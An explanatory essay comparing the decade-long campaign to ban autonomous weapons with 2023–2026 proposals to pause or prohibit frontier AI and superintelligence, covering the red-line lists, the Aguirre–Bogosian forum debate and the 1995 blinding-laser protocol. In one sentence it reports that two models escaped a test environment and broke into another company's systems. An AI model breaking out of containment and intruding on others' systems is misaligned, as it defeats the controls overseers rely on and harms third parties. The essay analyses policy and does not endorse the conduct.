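# What the debate over banning autonomous weapons teaches about governing advanced AI before harm occurs

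## What have people asked to ban?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human intervention. Human rights organisations, roboticists and some governments have sought an international ban on these weapons since 2012, when no army yet had them in general use. Since 2023, a partly overlapping group of scientists and campaigners has similarly asked companies and governments to halt or prohibit work on the most capable AI systems before the worst harms they predict occur.

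The weapons debate is about a decade older than the one over advanced AI. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI at Berkeley who has worked in both campaigns, writes in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that armies already use these weapons in some current conflicts. How much this history can teach about governing advanced AI before harm occurs depends on how similar the two proposed bans are.

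### The terms

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* in 2015. The letter gives as an example of an autonomous weapon an armed quadcopter that can search for and kill people who meet pre-defined criteria. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because humans make all the targeting decisions for those. Russell compares this kind of autonomy, which requires neither consciousness nor malice, to that of a chess program. People write the program and start it, but the program picks the moves, often in positions that nobody has seen before.

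A preemptive ban is a law that states adopt to prohibit something before it exists or is in general use. A moratorium suspends an activity for a set time or until a stated condition is met. In arms control, the usual precedent for a preemptive ban is the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, which Human Rights Watch calls the best example. The United States adopted something close to a moratorium in November 2012. That policy generally prohibited the use of fully autonomous weapons for five to ten years, though with loopholes, according to Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic in *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*.

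In the AI debate, the corresponding word is "pause", which means a temporary halt to training or releasing AI systems above some level of capability. Training is the long computation that fits a model to its data. A pause would usually apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the term covers different models over time. In March 2023 it covered OpenAI's GPT-4. By July 2026, when Nolan (2026) used it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, it covered GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.

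Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, though the wording differs in legal texts. A chess program that beats every human does not qualify, because it cannot do other cognitive tasks such as drafting a contract. Several leading companies say they aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade.

### Proposals on autonomous weapons, 2009 to 2015

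Juergen Altmann, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Rob Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield in September 2009. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called for an urgent international discussion about an arms control regime for military robots. The topics it listed for discussion included a ban on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems, and the worry that robots would lower the threshold of armed conflict.

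On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report that called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons preemptively. *Losing Humanity* argued that such weapons would lack the human qualities that restrain the killing of civilians, and that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for what the weapons did. It reported that some military and robotics experts expected them within 20 to 30 years.

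The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations coordinated by Human Rights Watch, began in April 2013 and modelled itself on the campaigns against antipersonnel landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. A month later Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, presented a report to the Human Rights Council. He shared many of the campaign's objections but called for national moratoria, which each country could adopt without waiting for a treaty. In October more than 270 engineers, AI experts and roboticists signed a statement, organised by ICRAC, in favour of a ban. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that in November 117 states agreed to take up the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects.

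The first CCW talks took place in May 2014. That month, Human Rights Watch (2014) wrote that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist", but pointed to precursors and military plans. In *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, Sharkey (2014) announced that with the meeting, the committee had achieved the first part of its goal, which was to start the discussion.

By the second meeting, in April 2015, the experts disagreed sharply about how far off the weapons were. Russell, who spoke there as an invited AI specialist, recalls that the arms control community still said 20 to 30 years, while his robotics colleagues said "18 months, tops". No state said that it was actively pursuing the weapons. Only the United States and Israel said explicitly that they were keeping the option open.

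Russell and the AI researcher Toby Walsh announced the open letter on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The signatories agreed with the roboticists on timing, calling the weapons feasible "within years, not decades". *Losing Humanity* had focused on civilians whom a machine might wrongly kill, but the signatories mainly feared a global arms race that would make autonomous weapons as cheap and common as Kalashnikovs, and available to terrorists and dictators. They wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Diplomats still dispute that phrase, which refers to how much human judgment an attack must involve. According to Russell, 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 others eventually signed.

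### Proposals on advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. It proposed using the pause to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit.

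The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue. It suggested the amount of computation in a training run as a workable measure of "more powerful than GPT-4". As a precedent, it cited scientists who halted experiments with recombinant DNA before the 1975 Asilomar conference set rules for them. The institute conceded that the coordination it hoped for would take longer than six months. No pause followed, and The Decoder judged that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace.

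A year later a group of scientists tried another route. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings among researchers from several countries, issued IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) in March 2024. A red line in this usage is a fixed prohibition on a particular behaviour or use of AI. The scientists listed five, and framed most of them as things that no AI system should be able to do or should do:

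- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or ability to cross the other lines.

Governments would register the largest models and training runs, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would stay within the lines.

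The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched on 22 September 2025, called on governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people and more than 50 organisations signed it. The signatories left negotiators to decide what the red lines should be.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the shortest of these texts, followed one month later, on 22 October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Russell, who signed, told reporters that it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. In the terms set out above, it is a hybrid, preemptive because superintelligence does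 not exist and conditional in the way a moratorium is.

The most recent text, "Pacing the Frontier", does not call for a ban. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published it on 28 July 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The signatories' main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, faster than people can understand or control the results. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI development, which they wrote the world now lacks, but they did not call for a slowdown.

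In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the letter's restraint was wise because people could sign it without agreeing that it was time to intervene. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose reply Mowshowitz reprints, thought the signatories were still "softpedaling" a danger that would get any bridge closed at once. The letter is the only AI proposal here that resembles ICRAC's in 2009, because the signatories and ICRAC both wanted governments to prepare for a restriction that they did not yet demand.

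### Who appears in both debates

The Future of Life Institute connects the two debates more than any other organisation. It helped organise the 2015 weapons letter, as its president Max Tegmark recorded at the time (Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*), and then produced both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement. It also paid for *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about tiny drones that hunt selected people, which premiered at the CCW. In September 2026 it joined six governments and others in sponsoring a forum in New York where ministers urged states to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons that November.

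Human Rights Watch, on whose Northern California committee Russell sat, wrote to him in February 2013 to ask for his support. By then he had spent more than a decade working on verification for the nuclear test ban treaty. He later addressed the CCW, launched the 2015 letter and conceived *Slaughterbots*. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute consulted him and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio on the text of the pause letter. Both signed it, and both also signed the superintelligence statement. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, signed all three of the institute's texts, and Elon Musk signed the 2015 and 2023 letters.

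*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer on the OECD's AI policy site, includes lethal autonomous weapons among the uses of AI that a red line might cover. On this view, a weapons ban would be one part of a larger agreement.

The overlap is limited. Portside's list of signatories to the 2015 letter includes Stephen Goose, who ran the arms division of Human Rights Watch, but his organisation launched none of the five AI proposals. In 2015 AI researchers wrote that most of them had no interest in building AI weapons, whereas the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" make their living building the frontier AI they want to restrain.

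### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Who would act, and where |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRAC, 2009 | Development, deployment and use of armed autonomous systems, as a topic for discussion | No end date | "The international community"; no forum named |
| Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2012–13 | Development, production and use; research only if it serves such weapons alone or is explicitly meant for them | Permanently | States, by a new treaty; talks opened in the CCW |
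| Heyns, 2013 | Work on or use of the weapons, country by country | Temporarily | Each state, at the urging of the UN Human Rights Council's rapporteur |
| Future of Life Institute, weapons letter, 2015 | Offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | No end date | No actor or forum named |
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4; other research and existing products continue | At least six months | AI companies; governments if the companies fail |
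| IDAIS, 2024 | AI systems that cross any of five red lines | No end date | National regulators, with new multilateral institutions |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 | Uses and behaviours that governments would specify | No end date; agreement due by the end of 2026 | Governments, by international agreement; no forum named |
| Future of Life Institute, superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | No actor or forum named |
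| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Nothing yet | Not applicable | The US government, in support of an international effort |

The last column shows one clear advantage for the weapons campaign. By 2014 it had a treaty body with a mandate to discuss its subject, whereas none of the AI proposals names an existing forum that could adopt it. The second column shows less difference, since both the weapons and AI campaigns try to spare general research. No proposal mentions possession separately, although a government that keeps a stockpile it may not use, or a company that keeps a trained model it may not release, would pose a problem. The 2024 scientists' proposal comes closest to addressing this, because it would forbid systems from having certain abilities at all.

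The AI proposals would also apply at an earlier stage. A weapon passes through design, production and purchase before a soldier uses it, and a treaty can intervene at any of these points. The pause letter and the superintelligence statement would forbid making the system.

### The argument they share

Most of these proposals argue that a technology will probably cause grave harm, that governments should prohibit it or suspend work on it before that harm occurs, and that they must act now. Human Rights Watch (2012) put this urgency in the headline of its press release, "Ban 'Killer Robots' Before It's Too Late". The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". The 2023 pause letter quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to limit the growth of computing power for new models, and replied that the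 point was now.

However, "too late" means something slightly different in the two cases. Human Rights Watch expected that once armies had the weapons, they would spread around the world and no treaty could reverse this. Governments could still pass laws, but with little hope of success. Some AI campaigners also fear that a ban could come too late in this way, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Their gravest fear is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. There might then be no one able to pass a law.

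To justify acting before anyone has observed the harm, both campaigns also shift the burden of proof. Human Rights Watch concedes that no one can prove that engineers will never make autonomous weapons lawful, but says that no one can prove they will, either. It concludes from the precautionary principle that states need not wait for certainty to act. The superintelligence statement would keep the prohibition in place until scientists agree that the work is safe. IDAIS would have developers demonstrate safety with tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

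Opponents of a weapons ban have replied that it is too early for one, that limits on particular missions would serve better, or that the existing law of war is enough. The first reply reflects a real difficulty. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, in a review of recent work on AI governance, traces it to David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Regulators can act easily early on, but they don't yet know the risks, and by the time the risks are clear, dealing with them is much harder. Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) gives one example of acting too early and one of acting too late. The United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a moratorium in 2001, and governments left social media alone for two decades and are now struggling with the harms.

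## Was the weapons campaign a rehearsal for governing advanced AI?

Practice on a nearer and smaller danger might ease Collingridge's dilemma, because governments would have some experience of limiting AI before they faced its largest risks. The Future of Life Institute applied this argument to autonomous weapons in a November 2020 post by its co-founder, the physicist Anthony Aguirre. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre (2020) called the governance of these weapons "a dry-run, and precedent" for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do.

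Aguirre wrote for LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, discussion sites where many readers worry about catastrophic risks from AI. He had the impression that some of them doubted whether autonomous weapons mattered much. He also gave them reasons to care that have nothing to do with rehearsal, including an estimate that extra wars would kill more people than the number of soldiers the weapons would save.

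### The parallels

The first item on Aguirre's list is racing. A company or country that thinks it would be catastrophic to come second in building general AI will neglect safety, and with weapons the arms race is literal. Aguirre thought such races easy to lose and hard to win, because a country can lose by falling behind or by keeping up in a competition that makes everyone less safe. His example was nuclear winter, in which even a country that destroyed every enemy weapon in a first strike would see its own people starve. Rivals therefore do better if they all hold back, but one that holds back alone may not. When a commenter pressed him, he agreed that the key problem is to create a mechanism that makes cooperation possible and stable. A useful rehearsal would have to produce such a mechanism, or at least show how to build one.

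He called government and military involvement inevitable for weapons, but for general AI he thought government involvement likely and military involvement only possible. This parallel therefore depends on who builds general AI. It mattered to him because the bodies that already discussed AI governance, such as the OECD, tended to leave out military questions on purpose to make agreement easier. They would get no practice in handling the national rivalries that he expected to drive the worst kind of race.

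Aguirre also expected both cases to involve secrecy and information hazards (facts that are dangerous to publish), but he did not develop the point. The motives for secrecy differ somewhat, since an army hides a weapon from an enemy who would counter it, while a company mostly hides its methods from competitors.

He asked who is at fault when a weapon programmed to obey the law of war breaks it. He then asked what should happen if a weapon "disagrees" with a commander who gives an illegal order. If the weapon can refuse, commanders may lose control of it. If it can't, using it in place of soldiers removes one barrier to atrocities, because soldiers can refuse. The designers of general AI face a similar choice, since a system that obeys everyone will also obey criminals.

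Kyle Bogosian, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as kbog, thinks the worry about blame is exaggerated. His sceptical post *On AI Weapons* lists the people a court could still punish, including the commander who authorised the weapon, the maintenance crew, the procurement team and the manufacturer. He adds that public pressure restrains companies even when nobody identifies a guilty person, and cites Google's withdrawal from the US military AI project Maven after its employees objected. His list shows who could be at fault, but it doesn't settle whether a weapon should be able to refuse an order.

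The most technical parallel concerns unpredictability. A weapon may meet a situation unlike anything in its training data, and its users need to know what it will do. But an enemy with its own autonomous weapons can exploit a predictable one, so designers have reason to make weapons less predictable. Two such systems could react to each other too fast for people to intervene. Aguirre wrote that this corresponds closely to the problem of controlling advanced AI. One LessWrong commenter disagreed, arguing that a secure system is one whose behaviour its makers understand, and that if researchers are in a contest with their own general AI, they have already lost. The objection shows a limit to the parallel, because unpredictability in war is partly deliberate, whereas people who fear losing control of general AI mainly fear that its makers will not understand it. Aguirre's comparison would apply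 more directly if several powerful AI systems were competing.

Finally, the danger shifts from incompetence to competence as systems improve. An early autonomous weapon might mistake a civilian for a soldier, and a later one might make mass killing cheap. The weapons campaign used both arguments, with *Losing Humanity* stressing errors and the 2015 letter stressing that such weapons would be cheap and effective. Aguirre thought it might be far easier to build a weapon that can kill its targets than one that can respect international law, which could require general AI. For both weapons and general AI, a ban that rests only on errors loses its justification once engineers correct them, even though the system may by then be more dangerous.

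### Why weapons looked like the easy case

Aguirre wanted campaigners to start with autonomous weapons because he thought they offered "the easiest possible opportunity" for military powers to reach an agreement. The weapons were unpopular, and no strong interest group was yet pushing for them. If countries agreed to restrict them, they would learn that restraint served them all, and they would have set at least one limit on what people may delegate to AI.

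His evidence on researchers came from a poll for the Asilomar Principles, a set of AI guidelines unrelated to the 1975 rules on recombinant DNA. The principle against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons received the most support. For the public, he cited a European poll in which 73% supported a treaty prohibiting the weapons. He acknowledged that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had commissioned it, that people probably understood the subject poorly, and that one study had found their opinions easy to change. Supporting a treaty in a poll also doesn't require giving up a weapon, as signing one does for a government.

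He argued that few if any arms manufacturers were making money from the weapons a treaty might prohibit, and that they could profit from defences against such weapons. He also thought a treaty should begin with weapons that invite abuse but give major powers little military advantage, such as the tiny drones in *Slaughterbots*. It should probably exempt automated missile defences, and negotiators could work out the cases in between.

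The premise depended on timing, and there were signs against it even in 2020. Aguirre mentioned in a footnote that armies had recently used some of the most worrying loitering munitions, which circle an area before striking, in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh. When a critic on the forum doubted that anyone was developing killer drones of the *Slaughterbots* type, Aguirre pointed to Turkey's Kargu drones as a sign that lethal autonomous weapons were relatively "easy" and "useful" to develop. His reply answered the doubt about danger but weakened the claim that these weapons would be easy to ban, since armies seldom give up what they find useful.

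### The objections in the comment threads

The main critic on the Effective Altruism Forum was very probably Bogosian, who had already written against the view that killing with an autonomous weapon is worse than killing in another way. The commenter argues the same case and refers to his own earlier posts on the subject. On LessWrong, the main critics were two people whom Aguirre addresses as Ben and Oliver.

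Bogosian wanted to lay the groundwork for safe, responsible development of general AI. He thought a complete ban on autonomous weapons would set the wrong precedent and throw away a chance to practise such development. Aguirre replied that almost nobody wanted a complete ban, and that engineers could still practise on non-lethal weapons and defences. He saw an opportunity for rival powers to agree on which decisions people may delegate to machines, and then to enforce that agreement.

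In that exchange Aguirre neither accepted nor rejected a ban on general AI as the goal, but his later writing is much clearer. Defending the 2023 pause letter on the forum, he wrote that a pause should last until developers can show outside bodies that building larger systems is safe, which might never be possible. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2025) calls for closing "the gates" to AGI and superintelligence altogether. Bogosian had therefore noticed a real disagreement. Someone who wants general AI built carefully has reason to want weapons rules that show how to do that, while a successful prohibition is more useful to someone who wants to prevent general AI.

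Ben mainly worried that if governments imposed a costly and pointless rule on military AI, companies would lose goodwill, expect more of the same and resist the next rule, which might matter far more. He compared Aguirre's plan to a country with no drug laws that bans the sale of poisons first and works out the rules for medicines later, but he doubted that a rule on autonomous weapons could be as simple. A rule that requires a human in the loop, for example, might only put an official in an office to press "confirm" without understanding the decision.

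Aguirre saw no reason to think that goodwill toward international agreements is limited. He expected each agreement to provide methods for the next, though he allowed that goodwill might be more like political capital, which a party can use only once. Oliver thought that most regulation does more harm than good, and he applied Ben's worry to the institute. He argued that because the same people were working on weapons and general AI, others would trust them less on AI if they backed a bad weapons rule. He complained that the institute had relied on viral videos and strong rhetoric without showing where its proposed rules would stop.

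In reply, Aguirre argued that having no treaty is also a policy, because armies will adopt some position on autonomous weapons anyway. He thought it was better to compare a ban with the treaties on biological weapons and outer space than with domestic regulation, and said those treaties had left the biotechnology and space industries healthy. Oliver answered that treaties, like regulations, have to be simple enough for parties who distrust each other, so they will probably fail in similar ways. The dispute remains unsettled because there is no general treaty on autonomous weapons that companies could resent. A failed campaign could still have cost the institute some credibility, but many prominent people signed its statement on superintelligence in 2025.

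Bogosian also thought Aguirre had the easy and hard cases the wrong way round. He expected countries to agree more easily on civilian AI, supercomputing or internet connectivity than on autonomous weapons, because defence companies could come to support the weapons and national security is a formidable argument in domestic politics. He wrote that AI weapons looked like a relatively easy area for military powers to agree on in 2020, but that this would change "in proportion to their battlefield utility". Aguirre doubted that civilian agreements would be easier, because hardly anyone cared enough to pursue them. He also thought they would be weaker evidence, since the aim was to show that countries can agree on something that matters to their armies.

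Bogosian's forecast has held up better. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues wrote in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that machine learning already allows autonomous weapons to replace soldiers in many battlefield roles. In slides on the paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues say it would be best if nobody had ever developed "killer robots", but there are now too many of them, and they are too useful, for a ban to win support. They observe that the weapons countries ban tend to be inhumane and not very effective, and that autonomous weapons are not inherently inhumane or ineffective. This explains why the support of researchers and the public had less effect than Aguirre had hoped.

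Ben's remaining objection was that general AI might not come from armies at all. He thought there was a more than 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful system would come from attempts to automate science and engineering or to sell profitable services, and he did not see how a treaty about warfare would help with that. Aguirre agreed that this was quite possible, and wrote that the weapons work would then be less relevant and international work like the OECD's would matter more. In 2023, his institute's pause letter appealed to companies first and then to governments.

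### What the campaign left behind

The campaign's success as a rehearsal depends on whether one expected it to produce a legal precedent, trained people and institutions, or knowledge of what fails.

The campaign's smallest legacy is in law. States had failed to agree on a ban by the end of 2021, as *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (Common Dreams, 2021) discusses, and in September 2026 ministers were still urging them to begin negotiating a treaty. The drafters of an AI treaty therefore have no agreement on autonomous weapons whose wording or inspections they could copy. The Future of Life Institute cited the 1970s halt to recombinant DNA experiments as the precedent for its own pause letter.

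It is also uncertain how much a treaty would have helped. The Ottawa Treaty bans antipersonnel mines, which are technically a kind of autonomous weapon, and Bogosian asked whether anyone had learned much from it about coordinating on general AI. Aguirre thought the Biological Weapons Convention was a better comparison and said people had learned something from it about governing dangerous technology, but he did not say what.

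If weapons were the easiest case, as Aguirre claimed, the lack of a treaty is bad news for any ban on advanced AI. If Bogosian was right that they were a hard case, it is weaker evidence about agreements on civilian AI. It would still be a warning about systems that armies or companies find useful, and companies already find frontier AI very useful.

There is better evidence that the campaign prepared people. The institute, Russell and Aguirre all moved from weapons to frontier AI, and the institute again used open letters with famous signatories in 2023 and 2025. But the people who moved were campaigners and scientists. Aguirre had wanted experience of getting "militaries onboard", yet there is little sign that the diplomats and officers in the UN talks have applied their experience to AI governance. None of the AI proposals since 2023 names the CCW as its forum.

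The overlap in people also does not show that the weapons work prepared them to work on advanced AI. The institute always worked on other issues besides weapons, so the same people might have taken up frontier AI anyway. They also gained experience elsewhere. In another forum comment, Aguirre described plans to connect technical researchers with the US standards agency NIST, which Congress had just told to write a framework for assessing AI risks. That work concerned AI systems directly and did not require a treaty.

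The weapons campaign has been most useful for showing what fails, although campaigners have not applied all of its lessons. Ben had advised writing a workable proposal before starting a campaign. Aguirre answered that experts produced many good ideas once they sat down together to consider what might work. This supports Ben's advice, since the experts could have done that work first. The later AI texts, including the pause letter and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, mostly left the details to be worked out afterwards.

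Campaigners may also leave a rehearsal unfinished. Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote that by 2024 autonomous weapons were receiving little attention compared with the risks of superintelligent AI. They considered the weapons a nearer problem because the danger depends on fewer assumptions about how technology will develop. They thought it was too late for a ban, so they proposed limits on the weapons' use, development and autonomy to prevent the worst consequences. These limits are closer to the precedent Bogosian had asked for than to the ban campaigners first sought.

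## Can harm that has not happened yet justify a ban?

One argument against autonomous weapons is that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it becomes. This argument does not depend on a forecast.

### Two kinds of reason

Christof Heyns told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that robots should not have the power of life and death over human beings. Peter Asaro, a founder of ICRAC, took the same view in August 2015. He asked in Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* what human life is worth if people let machines decide who lives and who dies.

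Human Rights Watch made a legal case for the idea in *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum for CCW delegates in November 2015. It relied on the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argued that letting a machine choose whom to kill infringes the victim's right to dignity. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself or only helps interpret existing rules.

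Other reasons for a ban concern the weapons' possible effects. In the same essay, Asaro repeated the campaign's warnings that they might misidentify civilians and leave it unclear who was responsible. He added that leaders might go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers, and that opposing systems might escalate a conflict before anyone decided to. Human Rights Watch quotes Heyns's fear that governments would use the weapons to terrorise their own populations and suppress demonstrations.

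All of these are forecasts and could be wrong. Engineers might improve target recognition, and courts might find someone to punish, as Bogosian expected. But if killing by machine is wrong in itself, a perfect safety record would not make it acceptable, and campaigners don't have to wait for a massacre to make their case. They do have to explain why the same objection doesn't rule out landmines, which also kill without anyone choosing the victim. Their argument is also unlikely to persuade someone who cares only about how many people die.

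Campaigners have usually combined the two kinds of reason, but in different proportions. Russell argued in *What if* (2015) that an arms race could only end in catastrophe, because armies could deliver tiny robots by the million and kill on the scale of nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch relied more on the Martens Clause.

Most arguments for banning advanced AI are forecasts. The 2024 red lines are meant to prevent particular disasters, and other campaigners mainly fear loss of control. Building a powerful AI system doesn't in itself injure anyone, so there is no obvious equivalent to an autonomous weapon's act of killing. If the forecasts are wrong, AI campaigners have fewer other arguments than weapons campaigners do.

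Supporters of a ban on advanced AI have two arguments that depend less on forecasts. The first concerns consent. The 2023 pause letter objected to unelected technology executives deciding whether to risk losing control of civilisation, and the 2025 superintelligence statement called for a prohibition that would be lifted only with strong public support. On this view, a company that exposes everyone to grave danger without their consent does wrong even if no harm follows, as does a drunk driver who hits nobody. The risk must be real, since harmless work needs no permission, but disaster does not have to be likely. The argument supports only a conditional ban, because an informed public could agree to take the risk.

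The other argument concerns human self-government. Suppose a superintelligent system ran the world well and left people healthier and richer. They would still have lost the ability to decide together how to live, and anyone who values that ability has reason to object. In the AI debate, this argument comes closest to the argument from dignity, since in both the objection is to handing certain decisions to a machine even if it makes them well. But it depends on one forecast, that building superintelligence would take those decisions away from people. An autonomous weapon kills people when it works as intended, whereas a superintelligent system could in principle remain an adviser.

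### Two ways to be wrong

A government that acts on a forecast may ban something that would have been harmless and lose its benefits, or allow something that turns out to be disastrous. The more readily it bans things to avoid disaster, the more often it will ban harmless ones.

When the harm is irreversible, supporters of a ban consider failing to ban a dangerous technology much worse than banning a safe one. Legislators can repeal a mistaken ban and engineers can resume work, so the main loss is time, but nobody can undo a war that kills millions or a permanent loss of control over AI.

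In 1979, the German philosopher Hans Jonas argued more generally that fear is a useful guide in a world transformed by technology, because people can identify the evils they must avoid more easily than the goods they hope to achieve. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) applies his work to autonomous weapons and adds that fear of nuclear catastrophe helped build public support for arms control. But that fear followed the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Asaro pointed out that Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell issued their appeal against nuclear weapons ten years after the bombings, and he wanted governments to ban autonomous weapons before anything comparable happened.

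Critics worry that this unequal weighing could forbid almost anything for which someone can imagine a catastrophic outcome. If a disaster would be 99 times as bad as losing the technology's benefits, a ban is worthwhile on average once the chance of disaster exceeds 1%. If the disaster is human extinction, almost any chance might be enough. In 2008, for example, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, sued to stop it because they feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth.

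The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the precautionary principle, as a rule against taking risks, also forbids regulation, because regulation creates risks of its own. A ban on advanced AI might delay a cure for a disease or leave the field to developers who ignore the ban.

One reply is that a story about a possible harm is not enough to justify a ban. Human Rights Watch appeals to precaution only where there is a significant likelihood of serious harm. The fear that a particle collider would create a black hole and swallow the Earth fails this test, because cosmic rays had already been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without doing so. There is no comparable record for superintelligence, so its danger is harder to dismiss but also can't be measured.

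Another reply is that very few technologies threaten to remove people's ability to correct their mistakes, so a rule restricted to those would not affect most research. This answers the charge that precaution forbids everything, but not Sunstein's point that a ban carries its own risks. Supporters can reduce those risks by making a ban narrow, temporary and international, but they cannot assume that every mistaken ban is easy to reverse. A ban that lasts until scientists agree on safety might last indefinitely.

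Toby Walsh, who helped launch the 2015 weapons letter, thought the case for a ban did not depend on whether the weapons already existed. Replying to the philosopher Jai Galliott in The Conversation, he pointed out that the Ottawa Treaty banned antipersonnel mines long after armies had laid them, and that states have since destroyed 46 million. He is right that a late ban can still do good. But the mines had already injured people, so the treaty does not show that governments will act on a forecast of harm.

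### The ban on blinding lasers

Governments have seldom banned a weapon before anyone used it. In 1899 they banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas, but armies still fired gas shells in the First World War. The 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers has a much better record, which is why campaigners often cite it.

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of laser weapons against people illegal. Louise Doswald-Beck, then a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who followed the negotiations, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. Sweden raised the matter at the United Nations in 1986, 1987 and 1988, without success. A 1988 American military legal memorandum, which the ICRC reproduces in its casebook, treated these failures as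 evidence that other countries did not want a ban.

The ICRC then collected evidence at four meetings with laser engineers, eye specialists, psychiatrists and lawyers between 1989 and 1991. Opponents of regulation argued that a soldier would rather be blinded than killed, so the third meeting compared the effects of sudden blindness with those of other war injuries. Thirty-seven officials from 22 countries attended the last meeting in a personal capacity. The participants disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding people with lasers, but the vast majority wanted a specific rule.

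By 1995 blinding laser weapons were close to production. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters 1996) reports that the United States had at least five systems in prototype and, by some estimates, had spent more than $400 million on them. Human Rights Watch reported at the time that the US military had sent two types to the Gulf War but had not used them. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered for sale a portable laser that it said could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away.

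The injury was also familiar. Peters records that at least two American service members suffered laser injuries in separate incidents during the Gulf War, and eye specialists could explain exactly how a beam destroys the retina. But deliberate blinding had not yet happened on a large scale. The ICRC already knew what these weapons did to the eye, so it was forecasting how many people would have and use them.

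Doswald-Beck thought that news that production was imminent helped the campaign, because ministries could no longer treat the weapons as a distant possibility. In January 1995 the United States was the only country to oppose any protocol. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry. The army still signed a $16.8 million contract for its rifle-mounted laser on 31 August. The next day Perry announced a policy against lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. On 5 October the Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser, of which it had planned to buy about 2,500.

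States adopted the protocol on 13 October. It has four short articles:

- Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unaided eyes or eyes with ordinary glasses or contact lenses. It applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions. It also prohibits states from transferring such weapons to anyone.
- Article 2 requires states to take all feasible precautions against permanent blindness when they use other lasers, including by training their soldiers.
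- Article 3 exempts blindness that is an incidental effect of legitimate military use.
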